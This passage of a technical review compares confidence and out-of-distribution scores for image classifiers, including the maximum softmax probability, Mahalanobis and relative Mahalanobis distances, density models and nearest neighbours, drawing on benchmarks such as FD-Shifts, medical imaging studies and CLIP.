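In this example, the distance helps detect ordinary mistakes. The classifier is wrong on 2.3% of inputs, mostly near zero, which is a fairly unusual value for either class. Ranking predictions by distance detects these mistakes with an AUROC of 0.90. The MSP achieves 0.96, and no score can do better because the MSP here equals the true chance of being right.

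Now suppose each input has 99 more features, all following a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in both classes. They don't help predict the label, so the MSP's AUROC stays at 0.96. The squared distance adds up all 100 features, and random variation in the 99 irrelevant ones outweighs the contribution of the useful one. The distance's AUROC falls to 0.54, barely better than chance. Real networks have hundreds of features, so this is a serious concern, although their features are never so cleanly divided into useful and irrelevant ones.

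### An early attempt to turn density into confidence

A year before the Mahalanobis detector, Subramanya, Srinivas and Babu (2017) proposed using density modelling to estimate confidence, in *Confidence estimation in Deep Neural networks via density modelling*. They objected that the MSP depends on the scale of the input, because multiplying an image's pixel values tends to multiply its logits too. The logits don't scale in exact proportion, because most networks also add constants inside their layers. For one ImageNet photograph, VGG-16's MSP was 0.92, but it fell to 0.88 when the pixel values were multiplied by 0.7 and rose to 0.97 when they were multiplied by 1.3.

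One method fits a Gaussian to the logits of each class's training images, with a separate variance for each logit and no correlations between logits. For a new image, it calculates the density of the logits under each class's Gaussian and uses Bayes' rule to convert these densities into class probabilities. The confidence score is the probability of the predicted class.

The formula doesn't guarantee low confidence far from the data, although they argued that confidence should be low there because a very distant point is about equally far from every class. In the two-class example, the ratio of the distances to the two means approaches 1 as x grows, but Bayes' rule depends on the difference between the squared distances, which keeps growing. At x = 10, the squared distances are 64 and 144. When the classes have equal variances, Bayes' rule gives a softmax again, and the information about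 distance cancels as before. With unequal variances, the class with the largest variance usually gets nearly all the probability far from the data.

There was also a numerical problem, because with many logits, nearly all the data lies far from the mean of its own Gaussian, where the density is extremely small. Subramanya and colleagues therefore multiplied every variance by the number of logits. This divides all the squared distances by that number, much like temperature scaling with T = 10 for ten classes or T = 1,000 for ImageNet. Part of any difference from the ordinary MSP may therefore come from this rescaling.

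They tested whether confidence falls as an image gets worse. When they added random noise, their score fell steadily on both handwritten digits and ImageNet photographs, while the MSP didn't. With JPEG compression, both scores fell as expected. Blur gave a good result on the digits, but on ImageNet neither score fell steadily. They also attacked the whole ImageNet validation set, after which confidence rose for 5,795 images with the MSP and 2,214 with their score.

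This supports their claim that the new score reacts to distortion more reliably than the MSP. It is little evidence of whether the score can detect mistakes, because they compared each image only with distorted versions of itself. A threshold requires the score to separate correct predictions from wrong ones across different images, and they didn't report how well it does this. They suggested that better density models would work better in high dimensions.

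### Lee and colleagues' results

Lee and colleagues added two refinements to the plain Mahalanobis score:

- **Input changes:** as in ODIN, every pixel moves by the same tiny amount, here in the direction that brings the image closer to the nearest class mean. The detector then scores the altered image.
- **Several layers:** the detector calculates a Mahalanobis score at the end of each block of layers, using that block's own means and covariance, and adds the scores with a weight for each block.

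A 34-layer network was trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on how well it could separate CIFAR-10 test images from SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. In the table, the FPR is the share of SVHN images accepted, rather than the share of mistakes accepted.

| Score | AUROC | FPR at 95% TPR |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 89.9 | 68% |
| ODIN | 96.7 | 13% |
| Mahalanobis, plain | 93.9 | 45% |
| Mahalanobis with input changes | 98.3 | 8% |
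| Mahalanobis with several layers | 98.4 | 9% |
| Mahalanobis with both | 99.1 | 4% |

The plain score beats the MSP but not ODIN. With either refinement alone, it beats ODIN too. All these figures were computed with the outlier label, not the failure label.

The best figures also depend on information that an operator wouldn't normally have. Lee and colleagues chose the size of the pixel change and the weights of the layers using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 1,000 images from SVHN, the unfamiliar dataset that the detector was later tested on. ODIN was tuned the same way, while the plain Mahalanobis score has nothing to tune.

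They acknowledged the problem and also tried tuning the detector without OOD images. They attacked the familiar images with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the classifier's loss, and tuned the detector to separate the originals from the attacked copies. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the AUROC fell from 99.1 to 95.5 and the FPR rose from 4% to 24%. For a similar network trained on CIFAR-100, the AUROC fell from 98.4 to 84.4, still above the MSP's 79.5.

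ODIN did worse when tuned this way, with an AUROC of 86.5 in the CIFAR-10 test, below the untuned MSP. Lee and colleagues remark that their attack-tuned detector outperformed even an ODIN tuned on OOD images. Their detector had the higher AUROC in 13 of their 18 tests, but not in the test of the CIFAR-10 network against SVHN.

### What the distance responds to

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, found that the Mahalanobis score's success came mainly from information the classifier hardly needs, even though the theory links the score to classification. They took the 512 penultimate features of a network trained on CIFAR-10 and split their principal components into the nine with the most variance and the other 503. They then used each group both to classify CIFAR-10 images and to detect SVHN images.

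| Components used | Classification accuracy | AUROC of the Mahalanobis score |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 94.1% | 93.9 |
| First 9 | 94.1% | 88.1 |
| Other 503 | 20.5% | 94.1 |

The first nine components were enough to classify the images as accurately as all 512. The other 503 were nearly useless for classification, but the distance calculated from them detected SVHN images just as well as the full distance did. These components vary little on familiar images, so the distance gives even small deviations in them a lot of weight. The 503 components aren't identical in the two tests, because the classification test split the raw features and the distance test split features with the class means subtracted.

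The marginal Mahalanobis score comes from a single Gaussian fitted to all the features, ignoring the classes. It also had an AUROC of 93.9 on the same test. In the two-class example, this Gaussian would have mean 0 and variance 5, and the best possible score would be at x = 0, where the two classes are equally likely. A score can therefore be very good at detecting house numbers even if it is useless for detecting ambiguous inputs.

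The low-variance components don't always help with unfamiliar images either. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) gave a CIFAR-100 network images from CIFAR-10, which are similar photographs of different classes. Only the 120 components with the most variance separated the two sets of images. The remaining components were about the same for both but made up much of the total distance, like the 99 irrelevant features above. House numbers presumably differ from CIFAR photographs in general appearance, which the low-variance components may record.

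Their fix, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the distance under a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data:

relative distance = squared distance to the nearest class mean − squared distance to the overall mean

Each distance uses its own covariance. A feature that is distributed the same way in every class adds about the same amount to both distances, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. For the CIFAR-100 network, the relative score raised the AUROC from 74.9 to 81.0, just above the MSP's 80.1. For a vision transformer pretrained on a much larger dataset and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, the relative score was slightly worse than the plain one, at 93.1 compared with 94.4.

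The relative distance also does something useful in the two-class example:

| x | Squared distance to the nearest mean | Squared distance to the overall mean | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 10 | 64 | 20 | 44 |

The density score now ranks the ambiguous point below x = 4 and still gives x = 10 by far the worst score. For ordinary mistakes its AUROC is 0.95, close to the MSP's 0.96, and adding the 99 irrelevant features doesn't change it. These results depend on the Gaussians being correct, so they show only that a density score can contain information about ambiguity.

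Real features often don't fit the Gaussian assumption. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) compared two vision transformers on NINCO, a set of photographs of objects outside the ImageNet classes. At a 95% true-positive rate, the classifier with 87.1% accuracy had a false-positive rate of 58%, compared with 31% for the one with 84.5% accuracy.

They traced the difference to the length of the feature vectors. If the features followed the fitted Gaussians, this length would hardly vary from image to image, but in the more accurate network it varied a lot. Images with short feature vectors got good Mahalanobis scores whether they were familiar or not. Even plain black images could pass as familiar, because they produce little activity in the network. The max logit behaves in roughly the opposite way, since it tends to be low when the feature vector is short.

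The proposed remedy is to divide each image's features by their length before calculating the means, the covariance and the distances. This lowered the average FPR fairly consistently across 44 ImageNet networks, and the best network reached an FPR of 18.4% on NINCO. The division discards any useful information in the features' length, but keeping the length generally made detection worse in these networks.

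*MahaVar* (2026) modifies the score by adding a term for how much the distances vary across the classes, since a familiar image should be close to one mean and far from the rest. In the two-class example, the squared distances are 4 and 4 at x = 0 but 4 and 36 at x = 4, so this variance could also help detect ambiguity. The plain score can still fail badly on some kinds of change in the input. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) tested it on classifiers of brain recordings. The plain score did better than scores based on the network's output when the recording channels were shuffled, but worse than chance when a filter removed the low frequencies.

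### Other ways to model the density

A Gaussian mixture gives each class its own covariance and sums the class densities, weighted by how common each class is. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) fitted one to the features of networks trained with spectral normalization, which limits how strongly each layer can stretch its input. For a CIFAR-10 network, this density detected SVHN images with an AUROC of 97.9, compared with 94.4 for softmax entropy.

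Adding up the class densities doesn't resolve ambiguity, and can make it worse. In the two-class example, both classes contribute equally to the density at x = 0, so a prediction there is no better than a coin toss. At x = 4, almost all the density comes from one class, so the prediction is nearly certain. But the total density is 0.054 at x = 0 and 0.027 at x = 4, which makes the ambiguous prediction look twice as trustworthy.

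Mukhoti and colleagues showed that feature density and softmax entropy also detect different problems on real images. They trained networks on clear handwritten digits and ambiguous ones with several plausible labels, and used photographs of clothing as the unfamiliar data. Feature density separated the clothing from the digits, but its values for clear and ambiguous digits overlapped. Softmax entropy separated the ambiguous digits from the clear ones, but its values for clothing ranged from low to high.

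They then trained networks on larger and larger subsets of the digit data. The density rose, while the entropy stayed about the same. A low density can therefore be a reason to collect more training data, though more data won't help much if the digit itself is unclear.

Subramanya and colleagues used Bayes' rule to turn a mixture's densities into class probabilities. But Mukhoti and colleagues prove that the mixture that fits the density best may not give the best class probabilities. They therefore use the softmax to judge ambiguity and the density only to judge whether the input is familiar.

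Nearest-neighbour methods assume no particular shape for the data. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) found in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* that the features of each class failed a statistical test for being Gaussian. Their method divides each feature vector by its length, then scores an image by the negative of its distance to the k-th closest training image. They set k to 50 for a CIFAR-10 network.

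The average AUROC over five sets of unfamiliar images was 94.6 for the nearest-neighbour score, 90.9 for the MSP and 86.5 for the Mahalanobis score. The Mahalanobis results varied widely between sets. Its AUROC was 97.8 on SVHN, higher than the nearest-neighbour score's 95.5, but only 69.6 on photographs of places.

However, the detector has to store the features of the training images and search them for every prediction. *ReMaD* (2026) warns that this can take substantial resources for large datasets, but Sun and colleagues note that approximate search takes milliseconds even with billions of stored images. The method cannot detect ambiguity either. In the two-class example, the nearest training points would typically be closer at x = 0 than at x = 4, where the data is half as dense.

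Finally, a density model can work without the classifier. Researchers can fit a normalizing flow, for example, to raw images as well as to a classifier's features. A flow is a network that transforms its input into Gaussian noise through reversible steps, which gives an exact density for each input. In their CIFAR-100 test, Ren and colleagues fitted a small flow to each class's features and got an AUROC of 76.1. Subtracting the log density of a flow fitted to all the classes raised it to 78.3, still below the 81.0 that the relative Mahalanobis distance had reached with much simpler Gaussians.

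A better density model isn't always a better detector. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) found that the densities of generative models fitted to raw images can't by themselves identify the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found cases where models that fit the training data worse were better at detecting unfamiliar images. Even a perfect density model of raw images would give a high score to a photograph of a fox half hidden by grass if such photographs were common in the training set, however often the classifier got them wrong.

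## The detectors compared on ordinary mistakes and changed conditions

A fair comparison of softmax, logit and density scores should use the same classifiers, images and failure label. Jaeger and colleagues ran one of the broadest such comparisons, a benchmark called FD-Shifts. They found that the maximum softmax probability (MSP) was hard to beat except on new classes, and later studies of ordinary mistakes are mostly consistent with this.

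### The FD-Shifts benchmark

FD-Shifts uses six datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN (house numbers), iWildCam (wildlife photographs), CAMELYON (tissue samples from several hospitals) and BREEDS (ImageNet classes grouped into broader categories). The last three provide test images of known classes under new conditions, such as a hospital or a breed missing from the training set. For the two CIFAR datasets, the benchmark adds corrupted test images. Images of new classes come from another dataset or from classes held out of training.

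Jaeger and colleagues trained convolutional networks on all six datasets and fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 transformer pretrained on ImageNet. They averaged most results over five training runs and computed the softmax in 64-bit arithmetic, so rounding didn't worsen the MSP's results. The table gives AURC × 1,000 for the transformer on CIFAR-100. Lower values are better.

| Test images | MSP | Max logit | Mahalanobis |
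|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14.2 | 23.5 | 21.4 |
| Corrupted | 69.0 | 79.0 | 83.4 |
| Unseen kinds of a known class | 70.0 | 86.1 | 158 |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 238 | 226 | 219 |
| New classes from TinyImageNet | 255 | 253 | 222 |
| New classes from SVHN | 456 | 452 | 470 |

For the third row, the network learned 19 broad classes, each from four CIFAR-100 classes. Every test image came from a fifth class in one of the same broad classes.

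On ordinary images the MSP is well ahead, with an AUROC of 90.3. The max logit (84.5) is slightly better than Mahalanobis (83.0) by AUROC, but the order of these two depends on the measure.

With TinyImageNet as the new classes, the order reverses and Mahalanobis is clearly best, but with SVHN it is worst. The AURC values are much higher in these tests because they mix familiar images with many unfamiliar ones, and every unfamiliar image counts as a mistake. Jaeger and colleagues left out the familiar images that the network misclassified. Even a perfect ranking would have an AURC equal to the error rate plus accuracy × ln(accuracy), which is about 189 for TinyImageNet and 417 for SVHN after multiplying by 1,000. Mahalanobis exceeds this minimum by 33 on TinyImageNet, half the MSP's 66, but by 53 on SVHN, compared with the MSP's 39.

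The SVHN result is surprising because Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector beat the MSP on the same house numbers with a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100. An advantage on one set of new classes may disappear with a different network or a simpler version of the score. The TinyImageNet result may be inflated, since those photographs come from ImageNet, on which the transformer was pretrained.

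The results for known classes are more consistent. With the transformer, the MSP had a lower AURC than Mahalanobis on ordinary images from all six datasets and in all six tests where known classes looked different. The gap was especially large on ordinary iWildCam photographs, where the MSP scored 86 and Mahalanobis 188. The classifier used with Mahalanobis was about two percentage points less accurate there, which is too little to explain the gap. The MSP also beat the max logit in 11 of these 12 tests. The exception was CAMELYON's new hospital, where the max logit scored 61.0 and the MSP 62.5.

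Scores that require extra training did no better overall. ConfidNet, for example, trains an additional network to predict the softmax probability of the true class. With the convolutional networks, its AURC was slightly better than the MSP's on ordinary CIFAR-10 images (5.3 against 5.6) but worse on iWildCam (143 against 62).

Jaeger and colleagues concluded that no published method in their study outperformed a softmax baseline across a realistic range of failures. They wrote that methods designed for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection lose their advantage when the new classes resemble the training classes, except for Mahalanobis on SVHN. But in their own table, Mahalanobis with the transformer had the best AURC in three of the four tests with similar new classes, and did badly only on unseen animals in iWildCam.

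The 2022 benchmark used convolutional networks that were small or already old, such as VGG-13 and ResNet-50. It tested Mahalanobis distance only with the transformer, and it didn't include the energy score, the logit margin, the relative Mahalanobis distance or nearest neighbours. It is still strong evidence against assuming that a good OOD score will detect mistakes, but because of these gaps it can't rule out a better density score.

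### Later tests on clean images

*ShiftGuard* tested whether a density-like score adds useful information to the MSP. It used only clean CIFAR-10 images, with no distribution shift despite its name. Its classifier, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, misclassified 708 of the 10,000 test images.

The distance score measures how far an image's features are from the average features of its predicted class, after dividing each feature by its standard deviation. It is simpler than the Mahalanobis score because it ignores correlations between features. A logistic regression combined the distance with the MSP and entropy. It learned its weights from 1,000 separate images, 76 of which the network had misclassified.

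| Score | AUROC | Mistakes among the 5,000 most trusted predictions |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.923 | 8 |
| Entropy | 0.923 | 8 |
| MSP and entropy | 0.924 | 8 |
| Distance | 0.822 | 48 |
| All three | 0.881 | 34 |

Adding the distance lowered the AUROC from 0.924 to 0.881. Resampling the test images gave a 95% interval of 0.035 to 0.049 for the drop, so it is unlikely to be due to the chance selection of test images. But the interval doesn't include variation between training runs, because there was only one run.

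The combined score did worse mainly among the most confident predictions. With 90% of the images accepted, it let through 286 mistakes, only five more than entropy. *ShiftGuard* suggests a plausible reason. The MSP averaged 0.981 on the images used for fitting, with a standard deviation of 0.074. Predictions with MSPs of 0.999 and 0.9999 are therefore only about 0.01 standard deviations apart, although the first is ten times as likely to be wrong if the probabilities are accurate. Even a small difference in distance can reverse their order.

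This hypothesis is untested, and other ways of combining scores have helped. The result is good evidence that adding a second signal can make a detector worse, but it doesn't show that every density score would.

Kalita and Singh ran a much broader test of whether anything beats the softmax on clean images. Their 201 evaluations cover 67 combinations of network and dataset, each with three random seeds. Besides the usual scores, they tested a consistency score, which they computed by making six small changes to an image, such as rotating it by two degrees or adding faint noise. The score is high when the predicted class and its confidence hardly change.

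| Networks (evaluations) | MSP | Logit margin | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen convolutional networks (48) | 0.876 | 0.874 | 0.819 |
| Frozen transformers (36) | 0.891 | 0.895 | 0.855 |
| Networks trained fully on CIFAR-10 (42) | 0.920 | 0.921 | 0.904 |
| Thirteen varied networks (39) | 0.865 | 0.870 | 0.778 |
| Small ensembles of final layers (36) | 0.851 | not given | 0.786 |

The figures are AUROCs. For the ensembles, the MSP column gives the result for a single final layer. Averaging five layers raised the AUROC only to 0.854. In every family the consistency score was worse than the MSP, even though it needs seven runs of the network per image. The logit margin and the MSP were nearly equal.

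On the frozen convolutional networks, the energy score did much worse than the MSP. Its average AUROC was lower than even the consistency score's (0.784 against 0.819), though the interval for that difference includes zero.

Each evaluation used 1,000 images, so accurate classifiers made few mistakes to detect. On STL-10, a set of ordinary photographs, accuracies between 94.5% and 98.2% left about 18 to 55 mistakes per evaluation. Small differences between the MSP and the margin are therefore weak evidence that either is better. The consistency score's deficit is better supported because it appeared in all 16 combinations of a frozen convolutional network and a dataset.

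One score did improve on the MSP. For the networks trained fully on CIFAR-10, averaging the softmax probabilities over flipped and slightly shifted copies of each image raised the AUROC from 0.920 to 0.939. The averaged score is still a softmax score, but it estimates the class probabilities better.

### Most ordinary mistakes lie between classes

This pattern occurs because ordinary mistakes are usually confusions between familiar classes. *ShiftGuard*'s classifier labelled 67 dogs as cats and 66 cats as dogs, together almost a fifth of its mistakes. The next most common confusions were cats labelled as birds, birds as deer and cats as deer.

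Detecting such a mistake requires a score that compares the classes, as the posterior probability does but a density score doesn't. A cat that looks like many of the training dogs can have a high density and still be hard to tell from a dog. An oddly shaped aeroplane can be easy to classify despite its low density.

Density can help detect ordinary mistakes, because ambiguous images often lie some distance from every class mean, as in the two-Gaussian example. This may be why the transformer's Mahalanobis score still had an AUROC of 90.4 on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.9 for the MSP. On iWildCam, its AUROC was only 67.7, compared with 86.5 for the MSP.

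Kalita and Singh's analysis gives more direct evidence that the logits already contain most of the useful information. A small change to an image can alter the predicted class only if the top logit falls, or another class's logit rises, by enough to close the logit margin. For the reddish animal, whose dog and fox logits are 4.0 and 2.5, the fall in the dog logit and the rise in the fox logit must add up to at least 1.5. Checking whether the label changes can therefore provide information beyond the margin only if the logits of wrong predictions move more than those of correct predictions with the same margin.

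They tested this by dividing the images into ten groups by margin and using the size of the logit movement to detect mistakes within each group. The average AUROC was 0.515, barely above chance. Wrong predictions changed more often mainly because they started with smaller margins.

The posterior can't identify every mistake, even on familiar images. Among the most confident mistakes on BREEDS, Jaeger and colleagues found images with more than one reasonable label. One showed a bird in front of a monitor, and monitors belonged to the training category "equipment". The image may have contained good evidence for the network's answer, so we shouldn't expect any confidence score to flag it.

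### When familiar classes look different

Under covariate shift, a density score can detect that the conditions have changed without identifying which predictions are wrong, because correct and wrong predictions may be about equally far from the training data. In the test on unseen kinds of known CIFAR-100 classes, the transformer still classified 80% of the images correctly. The Mahalanobis score separated its mistakes from its correct predictions with an AUROC of only 57.6, compared with 81.8 for the MSP.

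The MSP also gets worse under these conditions, but less severely. On CAMELYON, its AUROC with the transformer fell from 98.1 on ordinary tissue images to 78.6 on images from the new hospital. Kalita and Singh found a smaller fall, from 0.883 to 0.815, when they corrupted CIFAR-10 images for the frozen convolutional networks. The energy score's AUROC fell even less, from 0.794 to 0.767, but remained below the MSP's.

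Noise was the main case where another signal helped. It made the networks trained fully on CIFAR-10 overconfident, with average confidence 38 percentage points above their accuracy. On the four noise corruptions, the consistency score's AUROC was 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the logit margin's. Checking only how a prediction responded to slight blurring worked better still, with an AUROC of 0.878 against 0.753 for the margin. Blurring removes some of the noise, so a prediction that changes afterwards probably depended on that noise.

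This is difficult to use in practice because an operator would have to know about the noise in advance. A detector that combined consistency with confidence gained 0.13 in AUROC on noise when trained on labelled examples of the same corruption, but 0.002 when trained only on other families of corruption, such as blur and weather effects.

Shin and Kim report a more encouraging result for feature-based scores. Their detector, CANARY, measures how typical an image's features are for its class, focusing on variation that has little effect on the MSP. It matched or beat the MSP in 382 of 385 tests on shifted images across five networks, measured by AURC minus the ideal AURC. They chose its settings using only familiar images. The gains were largest where the MSP was weakest, including on ObjectNet and other sets of naturally unusual photographs. CANARY uses a different feature signal from *ShiftGuard*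 and was tested under different conditions, so its results limit how far *ShiftGuard*'s negative result can be generalized.

Sometimes the images look the same and only the mix of classes changes. In Kalita and Singh's retinal scans, 8% of the training images showed drusen (deposits under the retina) and 47% were normal, but the test set had equal numbers of all four classes. One frozen network recognized only 12% of the drusen images. A density score can detect little of this change, because each scan resembles the training images.

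The posterior, however, depends on how common each class is, and it can be corrected if the new frequencies are known. The correction adds log(new frequency / old frequency) to each class's logit, which is +1.14 for drusen and −0.64 for normal scans. Across the convolutional networks in this test, it raised the share of recognized drusen images from 14% to 53%. It improves the predictions as well as the confidence scores, but assumes that images within each class haven't changed.

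### Chest radiographs at new hospitals

In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, Bernhardt et al. compared nine confidence scores on six medical datasets without a change of hospital. None of the more advanced scores consistently beat a simple softmax baseline.

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a convolutional network and a ViT-B/16 on radiographs from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States, then tested both there, at Stanford Hospital and at two hospitals in Hanoi. The networks make a separate yes-or-no decision about each possible finding, such as fluid in the lungs or an enlarged heart, which gave 303,768 decisions per network from 25,554 radiographs.

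That total overstates the evidence about new hospitals, because 86% of the decisions came from the NIH. The main analysis also covered only flags, meaning decisions that a finding was present. The convolutional network raised 1,640 flags at the other hospitals, and the transformer raised 2,181.

The confidence score for each flag was how far the network's output lay above the cutoff for reporting the finding, measured in logits. Its AUROC for detecting wrong flags was between 0.61 and 0.69 across both networks and all three sites. This is much lower than the usual results on CIFAR-10, but the AUROC did not fall sharply outside the training hospital. For the convolutional network, it was 0.65 at the NIH, 0.61 at Stanford and 0.69 in Hanoi. These figures are hard to compare because label quality differed between sites. The NIH labels came from automatic searches of radiology reports, and the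 others came from panels of radiologists.

Even a weak ranking was useful. In Hanoi, keeping only the more confident half of the convolutional network's flags lowered the share that were wrong from 57% to 42%.

The cutoffs for reporting a finding transferred much less well. At Stanford, the convolutional network detected under 1% of edema cases, compared with 42% at the NIH, although it still did fairly well at ranking radiographs with edema above those without it (AUROC 0.83). A good ranking at a new site therefore doesn't mean the old cutoff still works.

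Chapagai and colleagues also tested saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a decision. They measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest and added this measure to a detector based on confidence and on agreement between the radiograph and its mirror image. The confidence intervals ruled out an AUROC gain above 0.011 at any site. In Hanoi the addition lowered the convolutional network's AUROC by 0.023, because mistakes were slightly more common at the NIH when maps concentrated on the chest, but less common in Hanoi. The study supports relying on confidence over saliency maps but not over the Mahalanobis distance, because it didn't test a density score.

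### Large vision-language models

Vision-language models such as CLIP can classify images without a final layer trained for the task. As *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* (2025) describes, one encoder turns the image into a vector and another does the same for each class name. The logits are the cosine similarities between the image vector and the class-name vectors, divided by a temperature. The softmax, logit and density scores can then be calculated much as before.

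On unfamiliar images, the max logit again does better than the MSP. *ΔEnergy* (2025) reports that CLIP's average AUROC over four sets of images is 75.0 with the MSP, 88.8 with the max logit and 88.5 with the energy score. This may be partly because the max logit is itself a distance score in CLIP. The image and class-name vectors have length 1, so the squared distance between them is 2 − 2 × their cosine similarity. The max logit therefore measures how close the image is to the nearest class name, while the MSP depends only on how much closer that name is than the others.

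A density model of the image features adds less than the FD-Shifts results on TinyImageNet might suggest. With a large CLIP model and six sets of unfamiliar images, *ClusterMine* (2025) found average AUROCs of 89.7 for the max logit, 90.1 for Mahalanobis and 91.3 for relative Mahalanobis. Plain Mahalanobis had a worse FPR at 95% TPR than the max logit (57% versus 45%).

Results differ widely between networks and datasets, which these averages don't show. *CORE* (2026) found logit-based scores the most consistent across network designs, and noted that covariance estimates can become unreliable when there are many features. *COOkeD* (2025) compared CLIP without further training, CLIP with a trained final layer, and ordinary classifiers, and found that each could do well or badly depending on the data. On texture images, a small ResNet-18 trained for the task was much better than CLIP without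 further training at detecting new classes similar to the known ones.

The evidence on CLIP's ordinary mistakes is less complete. *ViLU* (2025) tested mistake detection on 13 datasets and found that a softmax score worked well where CLIP was accurate but poorly where it wasn't. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, CLIP was right only 35.8% of the time and the score's AUROC was 64.1%. Cosine similarity to a class name may be a poor guide to the true class probability on types of images that CLIP classifies poorly, and the case for the MSP depends on those probabilities being in the right order.

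This weakness doesn't show that the max logit or Mahalanobis distance would do better on the same mistakes. Some researchers have kept the MSP and tried to improve the probabilities behind it. *Towards Efficient and General-Purpose Few-Shot Misclassification Detection for Vision-Language Models* (2025) does this by training with artificial features, which it pushes away from the known classes to reduce overconfidence. *ViLU* instead trains a separate model to predict CLIP's mistakes.

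## Why detectors fail on out-of-distribution inputs

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) compares the known classes, so there is no obvious reason it should detect inputs from outside the training distribution. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested it on such inputs in 2016, and the results ranged from excellent to barely better than chance. The table gives some of these results as percentages. AUROC here measures how well MSP separates in-distribution inputs, classified correctly or not, from out-of-distribution ones.

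| Training data | Foreign inputs | AUROC | Average MSP on foreign inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes | 95 | 72 |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of scenes | 91 | 56 |
| CIFAR-100 | Random noise | 88 | 77 |
| Handwritten digits | Random noise | 90 | 91 |
| 15 newsgroups | Five other newsgroups | 75 | 65 |
| Newswire text | Tweets | 80 | 81 |
| Newswire text | Weblogs | 61 | 93 |

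The digit classifier was 91% confident on noise, but the AUROC was still 90 because real digits usually scored even higher. With the CIFAR-100 classifier, noise was harder to detect than photographs of scenes, although noise looks much less like the training images. An input's score is therefore hard to predict from how strange the input looks to a person.

The newswire classifier labels each word with its part of speech. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute the AUROC of 61 to weblogs being close to newswire in style. Weblogs also contain nouns and verbs, so the classifier can still label their words correctly. The AUROC therefore doesn't show how well the MSP detects wrong labels on weblogs.

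### Confidence far from the training data

In the earlier example with two classes on a line, the MSP approached 1 as the input moved away from both classes. Something similar can happen in a deep network. If we ignore the constant added to each class's logit, doubling every feature doubles every logit, which has the same effect as a temperature of 0.5. For the reddish animal, this would raise the MSP from 0.80 to 0.95, and tripling the features would raise it to 0.99.

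In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) cite a proof that multiplying an input by a large enough number can make the confidence of a common type of network arbitrarily high. They don't think this effect explains most failures on photographs, because pixel values have a fixed range and an operator can easily check for values outside it.

Training doesn't prevent high confidence on out-of-distribution inputs, because the usual loss depends only on the training images and places no direct constraint on the output for anything else. The softmax also makes evenly spread probabilities unlikely. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that it uses exponentials, so a small difference between logits can produce a large difference in probability.

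### Why softmax confidence often works anyway

In the results that Pearce and colleagues collected, softmax confidence detected out-of-distribution images with an AUROC between 75 and 99, where 50 is chance. Methods designed for the task typically added only 1 to 5 points.

They explain this partly by how a trained network arranges its classes. Each class has a weight vector in the final layer, and its logit is large when the features point in the same direction as that vector. After training, these vectors have similar lengths and spread out almost evenly, at about 120° from one another when there are three classes. This leaves large regions of low confidence between the classes.

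One experiment tested whether the arrangement of the final weights matters by training a small network on three handwritten digits, with those weights either fixed in various positions or free to train. Accuracy was about 99.5% every time, but the network was good at detecting photographs of clothing as out-of-distribution only when the weights were evenly spread or free to train.

The other part of the explanation is that a deep network keeps mainly the features that distinguish its classes. An out-of-distribution image tends to have few of these features or to combine them in unusual ways. Pearce and colleagues gave a digit classifier more than 100 million random black-and-white patterns of 9 × 9 pixels. The patterns that received the highest confidence all contained rough traces of digits.

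A simplified formula combines both effects. Suppose the K weight vectors have length 1 and are evenly spread, and all the logits except the largest are equal. Let s be the length of the feature vector and c the cosine of its angle to the closest weight vector. Then:

MSP = 1 / (1 + (K − 1) × exp(−s × (c + 1/(K − 1))))

For ten classes, this gives:

| Strength of the features (s) | Match to the closest class (c) | MSP |
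|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.9996 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.70 |

Weaker features and a poorer match both lower the MSP, and the effect is much larger when they occur together.

Pearce and colleagues also estimated how much different causes contribute to detection failures. They trained a ResNet-18 on each of five small-image datasets and used the other four as foreign data. Softmax entropy had an average AUROC of 88.4, and a density model of the features had 92.6. They attribute the 4.2-point difference to foreign images in high-confidence regions away from the training data, and to ambiguous familiar images with low confidence. They attribute the remaining 7.4 points, up to a perfect score of 100, to familiar and foreign images that have the same features. This assumes that the density model is nearly perfect, so some of the 7.4 points may instead come from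 its errors.

### The argument that classifiers are the wrong tool

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li and colleagues argue that these failures can't be fixed with a better score. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Training rewards a classifier only for separating the training classes from one another.
2. The classifier therefore has no reason to learn what separates those classes from everything else.
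3. Logit scores measure how clearly one known class fits better than the others, and feature distances measure how unusual the learned features are.
4. Neither is the probability that an input came from another distribution. A familiar input can be ambiguous or unusual, and a foreign one can look typical of a known class.
5. When the necessary information is missing from the features, no formula applied to them can recover it.

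The logic is sound, but it doesn't establish how often the problem occurs. A classifier with a thousand classes has to learn many features, and some of them will probably also be useful for recognizing out-of-distribution images.

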